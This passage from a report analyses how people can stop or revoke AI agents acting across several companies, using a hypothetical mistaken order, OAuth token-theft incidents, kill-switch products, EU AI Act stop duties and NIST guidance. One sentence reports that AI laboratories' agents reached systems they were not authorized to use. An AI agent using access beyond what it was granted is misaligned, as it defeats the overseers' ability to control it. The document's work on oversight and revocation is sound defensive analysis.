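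Preparation takes more work. Someone has to write down every fact that each kind of action depends on, connect those facts to the companies that can confirm them, and make sure that no booking bypasses the check. If the carrier checks that the order is live but not the quantity, it could still send a truck for 4,000 coats after Alder has corrected the order to 400.

### Half-finished transactions

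Suppose everything works, and at 10:12 every company refuses further action on the order. Birch's stock system is holding 4,000 coats, and Cedar's agent hasn't booked a truck. The coats stay in the warehouse, unavailable to other retailers, because the agent that would have released them no longer has permission.

Four companies with separate databases can't automatically reverse an unfinished transaction the way a single database can. Zhu and Wang refer to the older idea of a saga, a long transaction divided into steps, each with a second action that compensates for it. For example, releasing the coats compensates for holding them, and canceling the truck for booking it. Zhu and Wang treat these compensating actions as separate work that needs its own authorization, so a stop that removes every permission also prevents the agents from cleaning up. Birch and Cedar could avoid this by leaving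 their agents permission only to release stock, cancel bookings and check the status of both, not to make new holds or bookings.

The lookup matters because the carrier may accept a booking just before the stop, and its reply may get lost. Without permission to look up bookings, Cedar's agent can't tell whether a booking exists, so it can't cancel it or report that none was made.

The order of the cleanup also matters. If a truck has been booked, Cedar should cancel it before Birch releases the coats. If the cancellation fails, the coats are still there to load, and Alder can decide whether to accept them. If Birch releases the coats first and the cancellation then fails, another retailer may already have bought them, and Alder would pay for an empty truck.

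Some actions have no adequate remedy. The carrier may charge a cancellation fee, or the driver may already have left. It might then be cheaper to let the delivery finish and return 3,600 coats. It therefore makes sense to put the strictest checks before actions that nobody can reverse, which are the ones Khan's gate is meant for, and to allow more freedom with the rest. Birch can make its stock hold reversible without any agent by letting it expire after an hour unless Alder confirms the order. The hold for the mistaken order then expires by about 11:00, but so does the hold for a correct order if Alder confirms it late.

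## What happened when companies revoked access across many firms at once?

Companies have already revoked access for hundreds of firms in a single day, though not to stop an AI agent. In 2025 and 2026, attackers stole OAuth tokens that software products held for their customers and used them to copy the customers' data. Ending the misuse required revoking tokens that many businesses relied on for daily work.

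The three cases below have first-hand accounts. Only Context.ai's product let AI agents act in users' other applications. Drift, from the sales software company Salesloft, was an AI chat agent for corporate websites, but it read customer records through an ordinary integration. Gainsight's product was also an ordinary integration. The cases show how quickly and completely companies revoke tokens when the need is urgent, but not how a working agent reacts when its token fails, because thieves misused the tokens in all three.

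### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Companies that used Drift could connect it to Salesforce, where many firms keep their sales and customer records. Salesforce issued the tokens for this connection, just as Birch issued the token that Alder's agent uses to place orders.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the misuse from 8 August to at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for the Drift app. Salesforce first said that a small number of customers were affected, but Google's threat intelligence group, where Larsen and colleagues work, told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected, according to a later Hacker News report (2025).

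The revocation on 20 August covered only the tokens for Salesforce. Some customers had also connected Drift to their Google email, using tokens that Google had issued. On 28 August, eight days after the Salesforce revocation, Google confirmed that an attacker had used some of these tokens on 9 August to read email in a very small number of accounts, and it revoked them. Larsen and colleagues then advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

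Also on 28 August, Salesforce disabled the Drift connection altogether, according to its *Security Advisory* (2025). Revoking the tokens hadn't stopped customers from reconnecting the app. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Salesloft's notice of 20 August had asked customers to reconnect it but hadn't mentioned that anyone had stolen tokens.

### Three minutes at Cloudflare

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift on its website, reported that an attacker logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days examining its contents. On 17 August, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes.

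Cloudflare saw no activity from the attackers after 17 August. Salesloft revoked the tokens three days later, so the revocation interrupted nothing at Cloudflare. The last misuse that Larsen and colleagues could date anywhere was two days before the revocation. The Drift case is therefore weak evidence that revocation stops work in progress, although the revocation did prevent the attackers from using the same tokens again.

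Cloudflare didn't know that the revocation involved its data until Salesforce and Salesloft told it on 23 August. It then found 104 Cloudflare API tokens in the copied text, because customers sometimes paste credentials into support requests. It replaced all 104 and found no suspicious use of them. But it couldn't replace credentials from other companies, so on 2 September it told affected customers what had happened and what to do next.

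Larsen and colleagues found that the attackers were searching the copied data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. These credentials didn't depend on the Drift tokens, so they kept working after 20 August. A copied credential is worse than Cedar's copy of Alder's store addresses because whoever has it can use it to act.

### Gainsight, November 2025

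Gainsight's software, which helps companies keep their customers, also connects to Salesforce. According to Gainsight's *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks*, by its chief technology officer, Prem Parameswaran, attackers had 285 Salesforce tokens issued between October 2017 and August 2023. They tested about 250 of these on 22 October 2025 to see which still worked, then used the working ones from 16 to 19 November. Salesforce detected the activity on 19 November and revoked all active tokens for the integration that day. This is better evidence than the Drift case that revocation can cut off an active attacker, because the misuse lasted until the day of the revocation.

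Investigators never found out where the stolen tokens came from. The newest was more than two years old, and Gainsight's logs went back only one year. Parameswaran traces the problem to tokens that could stay valid indefinitely unless someone revoked or replaced them. By late November, only about 23% of the stolen tokens were still in Gainsight's systems, because customers had replaced the others over the years. If Gainsight had revoked only the tokens on its current list, it would have missed any older ones that Salesforce still accepted. Salesforce could revoke them all because it had issued them.

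Salesforce initially named three affected organizations and expanded the list two days later, according to *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQS* (Krempges, 2025), which Gainsight published for its customers. Google put the number of potentially affected Salesforce accounts at more than 200, according to Particle.news' *Salesforce Revokes Gainsight App Tokens After Suspected OAuth Abuse*. This figure is less certain than the one for Drift because Particle.news is an aggregator.

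Customers again had to replace other credentials. FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, told them in its *Cybersecurity Alert* to replace any Amazon keys, database passwords or API tokens they had stored in Salesforce fields that Gainsight could read.

### Context.ai, spring 2026

In June 2025, Context.ai released an office suite whose AI agents could act in users' other applications. According to its *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), the company stopped an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment in March 2026, then closed that environment and retired the product. Closing the environment ended every agent process there. But the intruder had probably already taken some users' OAuth tokens, and closing Context.ai's servers doesn't revoke tokens that other companies issued.

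Context learned about the tokens in April from Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. A Vercel employee had signed up for the suite with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. Vercel itself wasn't a Context customer, so it wouldn't have been on a list of customers to warn.

Vercel (2026) says the attacker took over the employee's Google account, reached Vercel's internal systems and read settings some customers had stored there. These could include API keys, database credentials and signing keys. Vercel told customers to replace them before deleting any projects, because a stolen key can still open a customer's own systems after the project is gone. It also warned that the theft from Context might affect hundreds of the app's users across many organizations.

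The security company Trend Micro estimates that the intrusion at Context began around February. In their statements, neither Context nor Vercel says when the attacker first used the stolen token, or who revoked it and when. The case shows that an agent's permissions can outlast the agent, but not how long revocation took.

Revocation can't remove access that an agent gained without permission, because there is no grant to revoke. In 2026, several AI laboratories reported that their agents had reached systems they weren't authorized to use.

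| | Salesloft Drift | Gainsight | Context.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of product | AI chat agent with an ordinary integration | Ordinary integration | AI agents that acted in other applications |
| First known misuse of tokens | 8 August 2025 | 22 October 2025 (test); 16 November (wider use) | No published date |
| Detection | 20 August | 19 November | March 2026 (intrusion); April (stolen tokens) |
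| Revocation | 20 August (Salesforce tokens); 28 August (Google email tokens) | 19 November | No published date |
| Who revoked | Salesloft and Salesforce; Google | Salesforce | Not stated |
| Organizations affected | More than 700 potentially; 22 confirmed by September | Three at first, then more; possibly over 200 | Vercel and some of its customers; potentially many others |
| Other credentials to replace | Amazon keys, passwords, Snowflake tokens, Cloudflare API tokens | Amazon keys, database passwords, API tokens | API keys, tokens, database credentials, signing keys |

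### Noticing took longer than revoking

In the Drift case, detection took 12 days from the first misuse, and the main revocation of tokens happened the day the misuse was detected. In the Gainsight case, detection took 28 days from the first test, or three from the start of wider use, and revocation again happened the same day. Based on these dates, revoking tokens immediately on detection would have saved less than a day in either case. However, the detection dates come from the companies, which may have seen warning signs earlier than they announced.

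Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) explains that the attacks were hard to notice because the attackers worked through approved applications and trusted identities, which often made their activity look the same as legitimate use. According to Krempges, the attackers at Gainsight were detected because their requests came from network addresses that weren't on an approved list. Gainsight has since restricted its tokens to trusted addresses, so a similar attempt should now fail even if nobody notices it.

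An address check wouldn't help Nadia, because Cedar's agent uses its own token from its usual address. She noticed her mistake within ten minutes because the order was her own. If Birch's agent had turned a correct order for 400 coats into a freight request for 4,000, the mistake might have gone unnoticed until the truck arrived.

However, once Nadia has noticed her mistake, the speed of revocation matters far more to her than it did in these cases. A company that revoked access on the day it detected a theft was quick by 2025 standards, but that would be too slow to stop Nadia's truck from leaving. The copying at Cloudflare took about as long as Nadia has between noticing her mistake and the booking, so someone who spotted the copying at the start would have had just as little time to stop it.

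### One company's power to revoke for everyone

Salesforce cut off Drift and Gainsight without needing permission from each affected company or a list of the stolen tokens. It used the same power on 17 June 2026 to disable the Klue Battlecards app for all customers after detecting unusual activity, according to Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2026).

A company has that power only if it issued all the tokens, and no company in the coat order did. The carrier comes closest to Salesforce's position, since it could block every booking by Cedar's agent, but that would also stop the chairs that Cedar moves for Elm. Even Salesforce could not revoke the email tokens that Google had issued.

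Revoking all of Gainsight's tokens was the safer choice for Salesforce. On 19 November it knew of only three affected organizations, so revoking only their tokens would have left other customers exposed. The file of 285 tokens reached investigators the next day, in an email from people who claimed to be the attackers. Had Salesforce known which tokens were stolen, it could have revoked only those and spared other customers the disruption because, according to Krempges, each misused token gave access to only one customer's data.

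### The cost to legitimate users

That choice disrupted service for Gainsight's customers. They could no longer sign in to Gainsight through Salesforce, and the product could no longer read or update Salesforce records. Automated rules failed, including some that didn't use Salesforce, and the software switched off any rule that failed five times in a row. Three other companies, Gong, Zendesk and HubSpot, disabled their own connections to Gainsight as a precaution, although Gainsight had found no evidence that the misuse had spread to them.

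Companies revoked access in less than a day but took weeks to restore it. Salesforce approved reconnection on 11 December, HubSpot on 18 December and Gong on 19 December, according to Krempges's later *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQs* (2025). The Zendesk connection was available again by 24 December, according to the same FAQs. Customers then had to authorize the connections again. Some also had to replace keys for other integrations by 13 February 2026 or temporarily lose those connections.

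The Drift case affected people who didn't use Drift. Salesforce disabled all of Salesloft's apps on 28 August and restored all except Drift on 7 September. Cloudflare chose to disconnect all outside integrations from its Salesforce account, then restored them one at a time with new credentials.

Reconnection is also risky because it can release old requests that are still queued. Gainsight kept its customers' existing schedules and warned of delays while jobs caught up. When the Gong connection came back, the backlog and new traffic were heavy enough that Gainsight limited updates to two a day. Most of its customers wanted the jobs to catch up. But if Birch lost its connection to Cedar at 10:12 and got it back three weeks later, the freight request for 4,000 coats might still be in the queue, and Birch's software would send it unless someone had canceled it.

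## Who can revoke, and would that satisfy a duty of human oversight?

No single company can revoke every token in the coat order, as Salesforce could for its own customers. That power is split among four companies. Alder expects Nadia to stop the agent when something goes wrong, but she works for only one of the four.

### Who can revoke each token

The table shows what each party can do at 10:11 if the companies follow the OAuth standards and have made no further agreement.

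| Access token | Nadia | Alder's administrator | Alder's authorization server | Birch's authorization server | Cedar's authorization server | The carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issued by Alder, held by Alder's agent | Yes, by withdrawing her grant | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Issued by Birch, held by Alder's agent | No | Can ask Birch | No | Yes | No | No |
| Issued by Cedar, held by Birch's agent | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
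| Issued by the carrier, held by Cedar's agent | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The 2013 revocation standard lets a client request revocation of its own tokens. Alder's administrator controls Alder's client, and so can ask Birch to revoke that client's tokens. By the same rule, Birch's staff can ask Cedar, and Cedar's staff can ask the carrier. Nobody at Alder or Birch can request revocation of the token used to book the truck.

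Nadia has a "yes" in only one row, as an ordinary user of the purchasing agent. To stop the agent for all of Alder's buyers, she would need the administrator, who may be in a meeting.

Alder's policy can name Nadia as the overseer, but Birch never agreed to that policy. Bucci and Lu trace authority to sources such as a role, a contract or a law, and hold that no automated system creates its own authority. Nadia's role gives her authority inside Alder, but she needs contracts that grant her authority at the other three companies.

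A "yes" in the table also describes only what someone is able to do. The carrier can revoke Cedar's token at any time, but if it has promised Cedar that it will accept bookings, it might owe Cedar compensation for revoking the token because a stranger at Alder phoned and asked it to.

### What a contract has to fix

Suppose Alder and Birch negotiate a revocation clause. It has to settle at least four points. The terms below are invented examples.

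| Point | Possible term | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Alder sends a signed notice with the order number, and Birch acts on it without asking for a reason | Birch's staff discuss whether the mistake is serious while Cedar's agent books |
| Deadline | Within 30 seconds of receiving the notice, Birch refuses further action on the order and notifies every company it engaged | Birch takes ten minutes and calls that prompt |
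| Proof of completion | Within five minutes, Birch sends a list of those companies and a receipt from each service that now refuses | Nadia sees "delivered" and assumes that everything has stopped |
| Work in progress | Earlier bookings stand until someone cancels them, agents keep permission to clean up, and Alder pays the costs up to a fixed limit | The companies argue over who pays for the truck |

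If each crossing takes the full 30 seconds, the carrier refuses bookings for the order from 10:12:30, 30 seconds before Cedar's agent tries to make one. This works only if Birch's contract with Cedar and Cedar's contract with the carrier contain the same deadline. Alder isn't a party to either contract, so it would have to make Birch promise to pass the terms on. If Cedar broke those terms, Alder would normally have a claim only against Birch. A carrier with thousands of customers may also refuse special terms for one freight company.

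If Cedar books on its own account, revoking a token won't stop the booking, because it doesn't depend on authority Nadia delegated. Cedar can still promise by contract not to book anything for an order after the customer has stopped it. The clause should therefore cover every action taken for the order, whichever credential the agent uses.

Birch also has a reason to want careful wording, because if Alder could revoke an order for free and without giving a reason, it could cancel whenever it found cheaper coats. Birch can prevent this by agreeing to stop at once while keeping its ordinary right to payment for a canceled order. The two companies can settle any dispute over payment afterward.

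Someone must also turn the clause into software. Bucci and Lu point out that converting a contract from natural language into rules a system can evaluate takes interpretation. If the 30-second promise exists only on paper, Alder can do no more than claim damages after the truck has left. Bucci and Lu also want rules for recording the outcome when an action and a revocation coincide. Here the record would need a signed, timestamped acknowledgment, or Alder and Birch could disagree about when the 30 seconds began.

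### The kill switches that Okta offers

Okta, whose software manages sign-in and access for other companies, offers what it calls a kill switch for agents. In March 2026 it announced Okta for AI Agents, and IT Brief New Zealand's *Okta unveils security blueprint for enterprise AI agents* (2026) gave 30 April as the planned general release date. Okta claimed that one feature, Universal Logout for AI Agents, could instantly revoke all of an agent's access tokens and cut it off "across the entire enterprise ecosystem". In its product description, Okta also promises an off switch that instantly revokes rogue agents.

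An Okta support article that was online in June describes the kill switch as a slower, manual process. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the associated authorization server. The agent then can't get new tokens, but existing tokens stay valid until they expire or the administrator explicitly revokes them. Okta advises customers who need a near-real-time response to set up monitoring alerts and keep a written procedure for their staff.

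The support article is probably the better guide, since administrators have to work from it. If Alder used this product, its administrator would have two minutes to disable three components and then revoke the tokens. If the boot order relied on the same authorization server, disabling that server could interrupt the order too.

Okta plans to close some of these gaps. SC Media's *Okta enhances AI agent security with new platform features and Blueprint Alliance* reports that a broader kill switch will revoke active tokens and end sessions when an administrator deactivates an agent. The article also describes Agent Gateway, an intermediary that logs an agent's interactions and enforces policies on them. In July, Okta was offering the gateway only as a research release, on request.

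| Control | What it does, according to Okta | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Manual deactivation | Stops an agent from getting new tokens | Available by June 2026 |
| Universal Logout for AI Agents | Revokes all of an agent's access tokens at once | Announced in March 2026; release status unclear |
| Automatic triggers | Disable an agent that misbehaves | On the roadmap in June 2026 |
| Broader kill switch | Revokes active tokens and ends sessions on deactivation | Planned, as of Okta's 2026 conference |
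| Agent Gateway | Enforces policies on an agent's interactions | Research release in July 2026 |

None of these controls gives Alder power over Birch's agent. A gateway at Alder could block the purchasing agent's next call, but calls from Birch's agent to Cedar don't pass through it. Okta concedes in a blog post that its Cross App Access product covers a single trust domain and that covering several organizations "remains an open industry problem". Similarly, Microsoft's near-real-time cutoff for software identities works only for requests to Microsoft Graph.

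The same post overstates the problem when it blames the lack of a standard way for companies to receive one another's revocations. The OpenID Foundation had already approved the Shared Signals specifications, which define such messages. Alder and its suppliers lack an agreement to send the messages and act on them. Okta and 11 other vendors, including AWS and Google Cloud, have formed the Blueprint Alliance to write an open reference architecture for agent security, which will cover responses to compromised agents. The alliance could help if its members agreed to honor one another's revocations, but the architecture doesn't by itself oblige a carrier to refuse a booking.

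### The stop requirement in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out a duty that resembles Nadia's job. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under Article 14(4)(e), the overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it halt in a safe state.

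The duty covers only high-risk systems. These are mainly systems for listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and parts of law enforcement, and AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as lifts. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products.

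Buying coats is in neither group, so Article 14 doesn't require anyone to give Nadia a stop button. It might apply to Cedar's agent, because the listed uses include allocating work to people based on their behavior or personal traits, and the agent could be doing that if it chose drivers by their past conduct. Even then, the Act makes the deployer, the organization that uses the system, assign people to oversee it. Cedar would pick one of its own employees rather than Nadia, and that employee could simply end the program.

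The same problem arises if Cedar's system gets its driver rankings from an agent that another company runs. Cedar's overseer can't end that agent's process, just as Nadia can't end the process at Birch. Article 25(4) partly addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of services used in it to agree in writing on the technical access and assistance that the provider needs to comply. Revocation terms like the ones above would fit in such an agreement.

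The Act doesn't mention tokens or delegated authority, so whether withdrawing the ranking agent's authority would count as a "similar procedure" is open to interpretation.

Revocation arguably satisfies the duty, because the wording allows a procedure similar to a stop button and does not require it to kill a process. If every service that assigns shifts refuses the agent, the agent can no longer affect drivers, even though its program is still running. Revocation also doesn't depend on the language model following instructions, which is a good property in a stop button. And the overseer needs only as much control as is appropriate and proportionate, which may be less than an instant halt for a low-stakes task.

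However, the system has to come to a halt, and an agent with a self-contained token can keep acting until the token expires. The halt must also leave things in a safe state. Revocation can take effect partway through a task, so it could leave half the drivers with new shifts and half with old ones. The Act also requires that the overseer be able to interrupt the system, which is hard to reconcile with a procedure in which she sends a request and another company decides how to respond.

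The disagreement depends partly on what counts as part of the high-risk system. If the system is only the software that Cedar runs, Cedar's overseer can satisfy the duty by stopping that software, even if the outside agent continues the work Cedar gave it. If the system includes the outside agent, the overseer has to stop that agent too. The second reading better fits Article 14's stated aim of preventing or minimizing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, because a harmful decision endangers a driver just as much when it comes from a supplier's computer.

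Revoking a token and waiting for it to expire looks like a weak way to satisfy the duty of human oversight under either reading. Revocation would satisfy it much more plausibly if the overseer can trigger it herself, the services check the agent's authority when an action takes effect, and the agent keeps enough permission to finish or undo what it has begun.

### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started work on this area but has published more questions than answers about revocation. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. They ask how organizations should issue, update and revoke an agent's keys, and how to handle authority that an agent exercises on someone's behalf.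 They also suggest SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across systems, as a possible way to revoke agent identities. With SCIM, Alder might remove its purchasing agent's account at Birch, but Cedar's agent would still have its token for the carrier.

The project will focus on agents within an enterprise, where an organization has more control over them. The initial effort excludes external agents from untrusted sources. Birch's agent may not count as untrusted, since Alder chose Birch as a supplier, but none of the three sample uses that Booth and colleagues give (office work, security and software development) involves a chain of companies.

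Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, and describes the demonstration as still planned. The project's web page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (it uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI"), announces a summary of the comments and invites more. A separate NIST request for information on agent security drew similar demands. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare and the OpenID Foundation among respondents that wanted narrow authorization and "machine-speed revocation". Some of these respondents sell authorization or revocation products, so their agreement is weak evidence that the products work between companies.

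NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post based partly on the comments, recommends short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials and a separate identity for each agent, but doesn't discuss how to revoke them. It warns against relying on a person to approve an agent's requests one by one, because people who see too many prompts start clicking "allow" without reading them. If Alder had asked Nadia to approve 50 steps before the coat order, she might well have approved the 4,000 coats without reading the request.

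The most specific guidance is in NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), a December draft about tokens more broadly, written for US federal agencies and their cloud providers. It acknowledges that immediate revocation everywhere isn't always possible when services check tokens locally, and that cutting off every access token associated with a given user may be technically impossible. Yet it requires the services that issue tokens to make sure that the revocation of an identity token reaches all connected systems. An issuer could meet both provisions by notifying those systems of the revocation while some access tokens continued to work.

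The draft also recommends that access tokens last no more than an hour and that issuers consider Parecki's Global Token Revocation. It requires a trust agreement whenever separate security domains share identity data. It also requires cloud providers to tell agencies to what extent and by what methods they can revoke tokens, and agencies to assess the risks. Alder could ask Birch for the same information before signing anything. Compliance is voluntary unless a policy or contract requires it. The draft mainly addresses stolen tokens rather than cases where an employee changes her mind about delegating authority. NIST listed the final report as available on 15 September 2026, and its wording may differ from the draft's.

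### Mistaken and malicious revocations

The power to stop other companies' work can also be used to disrupt it, by mistake or on purpose. If Nadia types the wrong order number at 10:11, she stops her colleague's order for boots, while the coat order she meant to stop continues. Someone who stole the key that Alder uses to sign its notices could stop every order Alder has placed.

Birch should therefore check both that the signature is valid and that the order is Alder's. A valid signature proves only that the notice came from Alder, so without the second check Alder could stop a rival's delivery. Each notice also needs a unique identifier, so that nobody can save an old one and send it again. Who may stop orders should depend on how much the stop would affect. Any buyer could stop her own order, while a stop on all of Alder's orders could require two people, or take effect at once and lapse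 unless a second person confirms it.

These checks don't prevent every attack. Refusing any action that can't be verified, as Bucci and Lu want, is the safer default when an order is mistaken. But if the carrier has to check with Alder before each booking, an attacker can block the bookings without forging a revocation, by overwhelming Alder's server with traffic.

Automatic triggers can also stop correct orders. Suppose Alder places 10,000 orders a day and ten of them are mistaken. A trigger that catches all ten but wrongly flags 0.5% of the correct orders would stop about 60 orders, about 50 of them correct. Nadia's manual revocation is slower, but she can compare an order with what she meant to buy.

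A temporary suspension reduces the harm from errors. Chen and Su propose suspending an agent for a set number of seconds, which would be useful here if it applied to one order instead of the whole agent. With a 300-second suspension from 10:11, Nadia would have until 10:16 to check the quantity. If she didn't revoke the order or extend the suspension by then, the agents would resume buying 4,000 coats.

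Work stopped by mistake should restart under a new permission. If Birch revived the old tokens instead, it might also revive some that Alder had good reason to revoke. With Zhu and Wang's version numbers, Alder could authorize the boots again without reviving the coat order. A new permission wouldn't bring back a truck that the carrier had since given to someone else, so the contract also needs to state who pays for a mistaken revocation.
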